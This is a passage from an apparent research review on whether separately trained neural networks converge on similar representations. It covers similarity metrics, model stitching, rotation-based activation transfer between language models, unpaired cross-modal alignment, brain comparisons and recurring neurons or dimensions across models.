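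Balestriero and LeCun also prove when a simplified objective has a unique best solution. They treat the states as points in a graph, with stronger links between states that form pairs more often. The *k* dimensions of the best representation are the graph's *k* leading eigenvectors, which are patterns that change as little as possible between linked states. This solution is unique up to rotation if a gap separates the *k*-th eigenvalue from the next. If the two modalities have slightly different pairs, the mismatch between their representations has an upper limit that rises with the difference between the graphs and falls as the gap widens.

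The argument depends mostly on the condition about pairs. Two photographs or two captions of one scene can satisfy it, and Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs good views. But image models often train on two crops of one photograph, and some text models train on two partly hidden copies of one sentence. The crops also share lighting and camera angle, and the copies share wording, so a model can match them by representing those details instead of the scene. No rotation can align the dimensions that represent those details with the other modality, because a caption, for example, does not determine the lighting.

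Next-token prediction has a similar form, with a piece of text and its continuation as the pair. Because both come from one document and share its author's style, Balestriero and LeCun expected next-token prediction to align text with vision less well than good views do. The theorem does not cover language models, so this is a prediction. The best solutions of next-token prediction are also less tightly determined, since they are unique at most up to an invertible linear map.

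They tested the prediction on 29,000 photographs with five captions each, using the same captions and nearly the same network for every text model. These are the neighbour overlaps (*k* = 10) with DINOv2:

| Training pairs for the text model | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two captions of one photograph | 0.232 |
| Two masked copies of one caption | 0.132 |
| Next-token prediction, one caption at a time | 0.122 |
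| Next-token prediction, two captions of one photograph in a row | 0.132 |

The last row is a control in which the next-token model also receives the information that two captions belong together. Its score barely rises, so most of the gain must come from how the objective uses the pairs.

The difference was also large at scale. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures from the 2024 experiment, a good-view model reached an overlap of 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. When trained on next-token prediction, the same network reached 0.111 only after 900 million samples, 42 times as many. After 900 million samples, the good-view model reached 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with over 600 times as many parameters.

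The factor of 42 is only approximate. Balestriero and LeCun did not score the next-token model at any earlier point, so it may have reached 0.11 sooner, and they tuned the training settings only for good views. Each good-view sample also contains three texts, so the saving in text is only 14-fold. A bigger problem is that an AI captioner that used CLIP's image encoder wrote two of the three texts for each picture, so the text model learned from captions that contained information from a vision model. With the original caption and a paraphrase written without the picture, overlap was 0.060 instead of 0.107. The comparison between objectives is still fair, since they all used the same texts, but the comparison with Qwen depends on the captioner.

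Another of their experiments suggests that training on the same kind of pairs can make models agree even when the pairs are bad. They trained one image model on pairs of frames from the same video clip and another on pairs of crops from a single frame. DINOv2, which also trained on crops, agreed slightly more with the crop model (0.144) than with the frame model (0.132).

### Varying the data and the task

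Li and colleagues varied data and task separately by training pairs of small networks and comparing their representations with CKA. To vary the data, they gave both networks the same classes but varied how many training examples they shared, from none to all. CKA rose with the overlap for image classifiers and small language models, on both familiar and unfamiliar test data. The main exceptions were in a small generative image model.

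To vary the task, they made images that each combine a shape, a digit and a colour, and changed only the labels:

| Labels for one network | Labels for the other | Classes per network |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Digit | 8 or 10 |
| Two attributes | Two attributes, one of them shared | 80 or 100 |
| All three | All three | 800 |

Both networks always trained on identical images, but CKA tended to rise as their labels overlapped more. The task therefore affects the representation even when the data is the same. However, the number of classes rose along with the overlap, so some of the effect could come from the tasks becoming more detailed. That would fit the idea that more demanding training leaves fewer possible representations.

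Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures don't show that tasks matter more than data, because the experiments used different images and mutual information measures how well overlap predicts CKA, not how much CKA rises. The two networks in each pair also had the same architecture, so the experiments can't compare the effect of data or tasks with that of architecture.

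With larger, published vision models, the training objective also affects how well a similarity score generalises from one dataset to another. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 models on 23 image datasets. They computed CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one dataset were also most alike on the others. This held most reliably for self-supervised models, which learn without labels, and less so for models trained to classify images or match them with text. Architecture and size did not appear to be major factors.

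This result is about consistency, and a group of models can be inconsistent in this sense while still being very similar. The highest similarities were in fact between image-text models. The result is also observational, and published models that share an objective often share other things too. Still, it is a reason to be careful with results from a single test set, such as the Wikipedia pictures.

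Architecture may matter more in other settings. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a task with a rope. All the networks had the same design, but each received its images through a different fixed encoder. The reference network used DINOv2. In most environments, networks using either of two other Transformer encoders became more like the reference during training, while the one using a convolutional encoder, ResNet, remained very different. But ResNet was the only convolutional encoder tested, and its network performed worst in four of the five environments, so the gap could come from a weak encoder rather than a different architecture.

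Bangachev and colleagues looked for causes statistically, by predicting how much the models in 435 pairs agreed from properties such as size, depth, release year and amount of training data. Pairs agreed more when even the model with less training data had a lot of it, which fits their finding that language models agree more on frequent words. Pairs also agreed more when both models were recent. Since recent models tend to have more data, this kind of analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of release year from that of data. It also doesn't measure how much training data the models share.

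### Molecules far from the training data

Scientific models are a good place to look for the world's influence, because the same laws of physics apply to all of them, while a molecule can be described in very different ways. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional coordinates of atoms as input, others take a text code that lists a molecule's atoms and bonds (ethanol is "CCO"), and others take a protein's sequence.

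Edamadaka and colleagues mostly used the neighbours-only version of CKA from the 2024 paper. Text-based and coordinate-based models of small molecules agreed more than any image and language models had in the 2024 experiments. One reason is that the two formats carry almost the same information in this test set, because its atoms sit close to their lowest-energy positions. For proteins, sequence models and structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as in the best cases for small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of the most accurate model.

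Training data still had a strong influence. Two versions of the MACE model have very similar architectures, but one was trained on small organic molecules and the other on materials, and their representations were far apart. When Edamadaka and colleagues arranged the models in a tree by how similar their representations were, the models grouped first by training data and then by architecture.

Edamadaka and colleagues then tested materials-trained models on molecules far outside their training data. The models' energy predictions became less accurate, and they agreed less about which molecules were close neighbours but more on global measures. The researchers interpret this as a collapse in which nearly all the models fall back on a representation that contains little information. For instance, if several models represented only a molecule's size, they would agree on the overall arrangement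 but mix up molecules of the same size.

A high global score can therefore mean that models are missing the same things. Defenders of the Platonic representation hypothesis could reply that it concerns only capable models, and these models are not capable on such molecules. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because models usually become capable by training on similar data. Agreement on familiar materials could also reflect errors in the simulations that many of these models learned from.

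### Brains

Brains learn about the same world as AI models, but not from Common Crawl or millions of labelled photographs. If the world shapes representations strongly enough, models' representations should become more like those in brains as the models improve.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compare language models with brain scans. In 22 of them, researchers gave people and models the same material, fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the brain's responses, and measured how well the map predicted brain responses. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that alignment tends to rise with scale and performance, though neither fully accounts for it.

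The evidence on scale is mixed. Antonello and colleagues found that predictions of brain activity improve with the logarithm of model size. But larger models also have more dimensions, which gives the linear map more features to use in its predictions. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, were already almost as brain-like as models trained on billions. This suggests that the resemblance does not depend on web-scale data and that it levels off while models continue to scale.

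The trend in vision is less favourable to convergence. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) notes that artificial networks explain only about half of the variance in neurons' responses in high-level visual cortex, and that this figure has been similar for ten years. Linsley, Feng and Serre found that once models exceeded about 70 per cent accuracy at classifying images, more accurate ones explained these neurons less well. Gokce and Schrimpf found that as training data increased, models' behaviour kept becoming more human-like, but their match to neurons levelled off.

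Muzellec and Kar reversed the usual test and tried to predict the units of artificial networks from recordings of neurons. This was harder than predicting neurons from networks, which suggests that networks represent things that brains do not. Chen and Bonner found a small number of dimensions common to brains and to networks with different architectures and initial weights. Mineault thinks these results are compatible, because Chen and Bonner's method gives most weight to the dimensions with the most variance. Brains and networks could share a small core while each network also has many low-variance dimensions of its own. A shared core would be much weaker support for interpretability than a shared list of features, because many of the features an auditor cares about might be among the low-variance dimensions.

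Brains are also only partly independent of the training data, because people wrote the text, took the photographs and chose the labels. A network may therefore acquire human categories from the data rather than discover them in the world. Most studies also fit a linear map between model and brain, so accurate prediction does not show that the two have similar distances between representations or the same features.

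### Shared data or shared world

To separate the two explanations, researchers need models that learn about the same things from different data. The overlap experiments by Li, Vu and colleagues did not use such models. Even when two networks shared no training examples, the examples came from the same collection, with the same kinds of pictures and labelling habits. The rise in agreement with capability can't distinguish the explanations either, because more capable models often train on larger parts of the same web.

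Agreement between separately trained image and language models is better evidence, and so is the colour experiment. But people's choices about what to photograph and what to write about it could produce some of the agreement. The molecular models largely avoid this problem because fixed rules determine a molecule's text code from its structure, so the code's agreement with the coordinates does not depend on how people choose to describe the molecule. The molecular models are probably the best evidence that structure in the world can produce similar representations, although researchers still choose which molecules go into the datasets.

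A shared world is not enough to make representations alike, because the same physics governs molecules and materials, yet the two versions of MACE came out different. Shared data are not enough either, since networks trained on identical images with different labels also differed. In both theoretical derivations, agreement depends on which inputs the training treats as related. Two models can get the same relations from the world or from a common corpus.

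## Moving activations from one model into another

Two models can have similar representations without either being able to use the other's. A similarity score may be high because the models represent large differences between inputs similarly, even though their later layers depend on small ones. It may also be low because the representations differ along directions that don't affect the output. A stricter test is to insert activations from one network into another and check whether the second network can use them.

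### Stitching

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, credit this idea to Lenc and Vedaldi, who showed in 2015 that some early layers of a network trained on pictures of places were compatible with the image classifier AlexNet. In stitching, an input passes through the first layers of network B, then through a simple connecting layer, and then through the later layers of network A. Researchers train only the connecting layer and leave both networks fixed. The stitching penalty is the extra error compared with the intact network A:

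$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le \ell}) - \mathcal{L}(A),$$

where $s$ is the connecting layer, $\ell$ is the layer after which A takes over, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task.

Bansal and colleagues found that stitching together image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The drop was at most 5 points between a network trained with labels and one trained without, even though their CKA similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. Bansal and colleagues improved a network's performance by replacing its early layers with those of a network trained on more data.

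A connecting layer with enough freedom could learn to turn almost any activations into useful ones, so stitching could succeed even if the two models' representations were not similar. Bansal and colleagues therefore kept the layer linear and tried stitching in the early layers of an untrained network, which gave a high penalty, especially when the stitch was at a late layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using the same control to measure "unwanted learning". The control shows that the connecting layer can't account for all of a stitched model's performance, but it doesn't rule out that the layer contributes to it.

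The choice of training target matters too. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that training the connecting layer on the final output can be too lenient, because the layer can reach the right answer by exploiting quirks of the receiving network. Training it to reproduce the receiving network's own activations can be too strict, because this penalises mismatches that would not affect the later layers.

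### Plato's Key

In November 2026, Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford published *Plato's Key*, a transfer experiment with no trained connecting layer. It tested whether one language model could use another's representation of a subject to recall a fact. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the recipient model answers "Berlin". The researchers take a second model's activation vector at the word "France", rotate and rescale it, and put it in place of the recipient's vector at "Germany". The transfer has worked if the recipient now answers "Paris".

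They chose this position because of earlier work on how language models recall facts. The early and middle layers seem to build up a vector at the last token of the subject, and later layers use it to look up the answer. Cheng and colleagues call this vector a key. The map from a donor's key $\mathbf{z}_A$ to a key for the recipient is

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}_B = \boldsymbol{\mu}_B + s\,R\,(\mathbf{z}_A - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A),$$

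where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ are the two models' average keys, $R$ is a rotation and $s$ is a single number. Both come straight from a formula. Let $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ hold the keys for the same subjects in the two models, one per column, after subtracting the averages. Then

$$R = UV^\top \ \text{ with }\ Z_B Z_A^\top = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad s = \frac{\|Z_B\|_F}{\|Z_A\|_F}.$$

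The rotation is the one used to compute Procrustes distance, and the scale gives the donor's keys the same overall spread as the recipient's. In a made-up example, the donor's average key is (1, 1) and its key for France is (3, 1), which differs from the average by (2, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise and a scale of 1.5 change this difference to (0, 3). Adding the recipient's average key, (0, 5), gives the new key, (0, 8).

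Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, which came from eight families and had 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Their 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as countries' capitals and books' authors. For each pair, they kept only the facts that both models could recall and fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 of them. They then tested the map on facts about subjects that were not in the fitting data.

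The rotated vectors had a median success rate of 41 per cent, ranging from 34 to 46 per cent across pairs. Controls such as random rotations, or rotations fitted to shuffled subjects, never exceeded 2.2 per cent. Swapping in the recipient's *own* vector for "France" worked 55 per cent of the time, so the rotated vectors did about three-quarters as well. The recipient's own vector may not have worked more often because the rest of the network still carries traces of "Germany".

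Two further results suggest that the rotations reflect one structure shared across the models, not just a separate fit for each pair. Rotating activations from model A to B and then to C kept a median of 99 per cent of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. Keeping only 256 principal components per model preserved a median of 74 per cent of the accuracy, so much of what transfers is in a small part of the space.

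However, the donor's vector only has to indicate which country is meant, because the recipient already stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The vector can be somewhat inaccurate and still work, as long as it is close enough for the recipient to treat it as France. A successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that finer details in the donor's representation of France also arrive intact.

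The experiment also covers just one kind of task, and the fitting used only facts that both models recall. Choosing the layers on separate validation facts avoids inflating the test scores, but the results are still only for the best-matching layers. A further test used facts that the recipient seemed to store but failed to produce. For these, a rotated donor vector led to the right answer 18 per cent of the time, compared with at most 1.1 per cent for the controls, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026).

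### Why more flexible maps rarely did better

A general linear map can rotate activations and also stretch some directions more than others, but it rarely worked better than a rotation alone. The table counts the model pairs in which each alternative differed significantly from the rotation.

| Alternative map | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map (ridge regression), rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
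| Rotation after equalising the variance of all directions | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Linear map (ridge regression) | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Small trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Same rotation, with the scale that minimises squared error | 0 | 7 | 13 |

Overfitting is one likely reason. A linear map between two layers of 4,096 neurons has almost 17 million free weights to fit from fewer than 5,000 facts. A rotation still has about half as many degrees of freedom, but it can't amplify small, noisy directions.

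The length of the vectors seems to matter at least as much. Methods that minimise squared error predict vectors that are too short. If the rotated keys have an overall cosine similarity of 0.6 with the recipient's own, the error-minimising scale is only 0.6 times the one that Cheng and colleagues used. Switching to the error-minimising scale, with no other change, made the rotation significantly worse in 13 pairs. Rescaling the linear map made it perform as well as the rotation. The comparison therefore shows that stretching adds little for this task, not that the true relation between models is a rotation.

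A map with lower error can be worse at matching. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models that each learned a single language. A rotation matched 88.7 per cent of sentences to their translations, outperforming more flexible maps that had lower squared error. According to the paper, flexible maps reduce the error by stretching the axes, which distorts the angles used for matching.

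### Whether this validates the Platonic hypothesis

Two days after Plato's Key came out, the AI researcher Andrew Trask (2026) concluded in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that networks are converging on "the same neurons", and that 99.99 per cent of training may reproduce what earlier runs had found.

The claim that the neurons are the same contradicts the result. Researchers need a rotation because each neuron in one model corresponds to a mixture of many neurons in the other. If the neurons were the same, researchers could copy the activations directly, or at most reorder them. The experiment also doesn't support the figure of 99.99 per cent. The nearest number is the 99 per cent for chained rotations, which compares one kind of transfer with another and doesn't measure how much two models have in common.

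The Platonic hypothesis also makes two claims that the experiment doesn't test well. One is that models converge across different data and modalities, but all 12 models are language models, probably with much of their training text in common. The other is that models become more alike as they become more capable. Seven of the 20 pairs have the same recipient, Llama 3.1 8B, so they allow a rough check:

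| Donor | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41% |
| GLM-4 9B | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35% |

Accuracy doesn't show the predicted rise with the donor's size, and it was lowest for the largest donor. Each pair used a somewhat different set of facts, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

Trask also argues that interpretability is probably solvable, because researchers can now locate concepts well enough to transplant them. But Cheng and colleagues transplanted the whole vector at one position, so they did not need to know which concepts it contained or how the model had stored them.

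### Alignment without pairs

All the maps so far depend on knowing which vectors in one model correspond to which in the other. If two models have the same geometry, it should be possible to align them by shape alone, as one could match two unlabelled outlines of the same coastline. This would reduce the worry about stitching, because the map would never be trained on correct answers.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator on a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different texts. It has three main goals:

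- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector translated to the other model and back should end up where it started.
- Inner products between texts should survive translation.

For embedding models built on different underlying networks, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other of the 8,192 candidates in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, the same pairs of models succeeded in 1 to 60 per cent of cases. Translation to or from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, succeeded in 0 to 72 per cent. Jha and colleagues call their conclusion the "strong" Platonic representation hypothesis, but they limit it to models with the same objective and modality.

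The vec2vec paper also reported the best of several training runs, because the training is unstable. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, averaged over runs and found that vec2vec did only slightly better than chance. Their method solved the same text task almost perfectly with a single rotation. The claim about shared geometry therefore still has support, even though the method first used to support it proved unreliable.

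Schnaus and colleagues then aligned image models with language models, again without pairs. Their method works as follows:

1. Sort a sample of picture vectors into 30 clusters, and do the same with caption vectors.
2. Match the two sets of clusters so that the similarities among the picture clusters agree as well as possible with those among the caption clusters, as measured by CKA.
3. Repeat this on 30 random samples, and use the combined result to guess which picture goes with which caption.
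4. Fit a rotation to the guessed pairs, use it to make better guesses, and repeat.

Across 21 pairs of models, an average of 15.4 per cent of captions ended up closer to a picture than its true caption did. Random matching would give 50 per cent, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, gets 0.06 per cent. The alignment is far better than chance but too coarse to find the right caption. The method also worked when the pictures and captions came from different datasets, though somewhat less well (23.6 per cent), so it doesn't depend on a hidden one-to-one pairing. However, the texts were all descriptions of pictures, and Schnaus and colleagues note that most text on the web is not.

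These results fit the finding of Koepke and colleagues that image and language models share broad categories more than fine detail. They also show that similarity scores can predict transfer, since CKA explained 69 per cent of the variation in how well the alignment worked across pairs of modalities from fields such as medicine, chemistry and astronomy. But CKA requires known pairs, so nobody can yet check in advance whether an alignment without pairs is likely to succeed.

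### Directions between inputs

Two models might also agree about the direction from one input to another while placing both inputs differently. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, tested this on 44 vision and language models. They fitted one rotation per pair of models and computed

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}_i-\mathbf{a}_j,\ \mathbf{b}_i-\mathbf{b}_j),$$

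where $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_i$ are the aligned vectors for input $i$ in the two models. For concepts such as "dog" and "cat", each represented by an average over its members, the results were:

| Models compared | Similarity of differences | Similarity of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| A vision and a language model | 0.49 | 0.25 |

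For untrained networks, the similarity of differences was close to zero.

Much of the gap between the columns arises because Shang and colleagues add each model's average vector back before comparing positions. The average is the same for every input, so it cancels out when one vector is subtracted from another, but it lowers the similarity of positions whenever two models have different averages. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the averages at the start.

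The agreement is also less strict than "one rotation" suggests, because Shang and colleagues first equalise the variance of each model's directions, which removes any difference in how the models stretch them. Their result is closer to agreement up to a linear map. They also leave open whether this geometry is the only one a capable model could have.

Shadow Casting adds information from one model to another. In one test, it improved CLIP by feeding it representations from DINO, a vision model trained without text. But the method used small modules trained on captioned pictures, so the improvement doesn't show that CLIP could use DINO's activations unchanged.

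Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, moved directions between models without training any such modules. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word:

$$\mathbf{v}_t = J^\top \mathbf{u}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score word $t$ at the output, and $J$ records how small changes at the layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. Adding such a vector to the activations steers the model towards the word. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated vectors had 92 per cent of the steering effect of the best general linear map.

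Rotations also worked across modalities. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text, and added it to Qwen3-VL 2B's image activations for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then generated the answer that the picture showed an elephant.

Qwen3-VL learned from pictures and text together, so the stronger evidence comes from 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. After fitting a rotation on fewer than 600 class names, Murphy and Brostow could use a word's vector from a language model to make a classifier rank the matching class above almost all others, even for classes not used in the fitting. The reverse direction also worked. However, the classifiers learned from human labels, so they had been trained to separate the same categories that the words name.

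### A study in which transfer mostly failed

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) used a small trained network as the map and got much weaker results. For three pairs of language models, the mapped vector for a question was closest to the recipient's own vector for that question 45 to 50 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent by chance. For a fourth pair, whose recipient was the encoder of FLAN-T5, the result was exactly at chance. For the other three pairs, Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the mapped vectors into the recipient as it generated text, and checked whether the output resembled the original question more than it resembled any of 19 others. It did in 23.3 per cent of trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, compared with none for a control. It never did in the two pairs with Mistral 7B as the recipient.

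The study shows that a good match between activations does not guarantee that the receiving model can use them. Even in the successful transfers, the output was only loosely related to the original question. For example, after receiving a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

The title's claim that transfer depends on architecture is harder to support. Phi-3 and Mistral are both decoder-only Transformers, and they also differ in size and in whether they were trained to follow instructions. The one positive result comes from 30 trials with only ten questions and has a corrected *p*-value of 0.047. Cheng and colleagues transferred keys from Llama 3.1 8B to Mistral 7B with 34 per cent accuracy. They inserted each vector at the subject of a factual prompt, in layers chosen because they worked well, whereas Cárdenas Piepereit used a fixed middle layer and the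 last token of the prompt "Answer:". These differences in method could explain the failure even if the models are compatible.

### What a rotation implies about features

Two networks can behave alike without their activations being related by a rotation, because later layers can undo any invertible linear map, even one that distorts angles. If the maps between separately trained models mostly preserve angles anyway, something in training must favour this. Ziyin and Chuang, in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain how this happens in simplified networks with only linear layers. In most of the best solutions, the networks' activations are not related by a rotation, but stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the solutions where they are. It is unknown whether the same mechanism operates in language models.

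A rotation carries linear structure from one model to the other. If the donor's vector is a sum of feature directions, then

$$R\,(a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots) = a_1(R\mathbf{d}_1) + a_2(R\mathbf{d}_2) + \dots,$$

so the rotated vector is a sum of rotated directions with the same strengths. To the extent that the rotation fits, a model that matches one with linear features has linear features too.

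Successful transfer doesn't show that either model's features are single directions. A rotation preserves every shape, including the circle of weekdays, so transfer would work just as well if the features were not single directions.

A rotation also doesn't favour one list of features over another, and swapping in the whole vector for "France" gives the same result however that vector is divided into features. The word vectors of Murphy and Brostow seem more specific, but they chose the words in advance. If the vectors for "elephant" and "invoice" both transfer, so does their sum, and for small changes its effect on the output is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Successful transfer is therefore no reason to count "elephant" as a feature and "elephant plus invoice" as a mixture. Researchers need another criterion, such as sparsity, to distinguish them.

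## Neurons and sparse features that recur across models

A rotation can map one model's activations onto another's without showing which directions are features. To find out whether models share individual features, researchers have to identify units in each model separately, either neurons or sparse autoencoder latents, and check whether they have counterparts in the other. Two models can fail this test even if a rotation maps one perfectly onto the other, as the rotated-headlines example showed.

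### Matching neuron by neuron

In 2015, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues introduced the name "convergent learning". They trained several copies of AlexNet from different starting weights and paired neurons from different copies whose activations correlated. Some neurons had a close partner in every copy, while others had none. Groups of neurons often spanned the same small subspace in two copies, although the individual neurons pointed in different directions.

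In 2023, Amil Dravid, Alexei Efros and two colleagues searched for "Rosetta neurons", neurons in different vision models that fire on the same parts of the same pictures. They found some that recur across classifiers, self-supervised models and image generators. A search of this kind shows that such neurons exist but not how common they are.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues estimated the share of neurons that recur across GPT-2 language models trained from five different random seeds. They correlated the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens and found that only 1 to 5 per cent consistently fired on the same inputs across models. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation. The exact share depends on the correlation required for a match, but it is low even though the models compared had the same data, size and architecture.

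There may be so few matches because the models learned different features, or because they learned the same features and mixed them differently into their neurons.

### Recurring dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied a much more varied set of networks. They think that single neurons are too fine-grained to correspond across models, so they took apart each model's table of similarities between pictures instead:

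1. They ran 22,248 photographs through every model, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took the activations of the next-to-last layer.
2. They scored the similarity of every pair of photographs between 0 and 1, which gives a table $S$.
3. They looked for 50 dimensions that reproduce the table. Each dimension gives every photograph a loading of zero or more, and the loadings form a matrix $W$ with $S \approx WW^\top$.
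4. They paired the dimensions of every two models one-to-one. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine with its partners in the 161 other models, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has loadings of 0.8 on "animal" and 0.4 on "brown", one of a cat has 0.8 and 0.1, and one of a loaf of bread has 0 and 0.5. The similarity between the dog and the cat is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.68, and the similarity between the dog and the loaf is 0.2.

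The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The median score between independent runs on the same model was 0.84, so the best dimensions reached 64 per cent of that ceiling. Pixels, random noise and untrained networks scored near zero.

Mahner and colleagues then showed people the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked what the photographs had in common. The raters found no shared concept or appearance for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. For 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, they identified a shared concept such as food, with or without a shared appearance.

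This is encouraging for interpretability, but the recurring dimensions are no more important than the others. Mahner and colleagues removed individual dimensions and measured how much less accurately the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarity table. The correlation between this loss in accuracy and the removed dimension's universality was only 0.01. An auditor who studied only the recurring dimensions would therefore miss much of what each model represents, and most of what they missed would be hard to interpret.

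They also tested what makes a model's dimensions universal. Accuracy on ImageNet and number of parameters had essentially no correlation with universality. For other factors, they compared groups of models that differed in as little else as possible:

| What differed | Models | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, among ImageNet classifiers | 64 | Not significant |
| Visual task, with the same network and pictures | 23 | Large, and highest for recognising objects and scenes |
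| Self-supervised objective | 10 | Higher for contrastive methods, not significant (*p* = 0.065) |
| Training with or without captions | 9 | Not significant |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | None visible |
| Web dataset, among CLIP models | 7 | Less variation than among seven random models |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. The evidence is good for architecture and dataset size but weaker for the objective, because several of the groups are too small to rule out a real difference. In the comparison with nine models, the objective accounted for an estimated 38 per cent of the variance, but the result wasn't significant. The one large effect in the table came from changing the task. The content of the data can matter too, since a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, against about 0.10 for networks trained on varied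 objects.

Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and at predicting which of three pictures people would call the odd one out (0.76). Post-training towards human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine models. The recurring dimensions may therefore reflect the visual world that models and primates share. But they may also reflect people's choice of tasks, since Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models were built for tasks that humans find useful.

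The method also limits what the recurrence can show about features. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change its similarity table, so it doesn't change the 50 dimensions, which come from requiring the loadings to be non-negative. The same dimensions would appear whether the model computed with "animal" and "brown" or with some mixture of the two. Mahner and colleagues also note that their decomposition can't recover features in superposition.

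### Whether neurons are tangled in the first place

Most researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders because they believed that superposition mixes unrelated features in single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that described a neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape shared by cats and cars.

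*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The network appeared to be storing the car feature among other features so that later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit that might show this.

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier in these studies. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron stood for cars in general where a larger network had many neurons for specific cars.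 If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated concepts.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, since the two can mean different things. About 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Related jobs often arise as a neuron comes to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". These figures are preliminary and, as Cammarata says, depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes.

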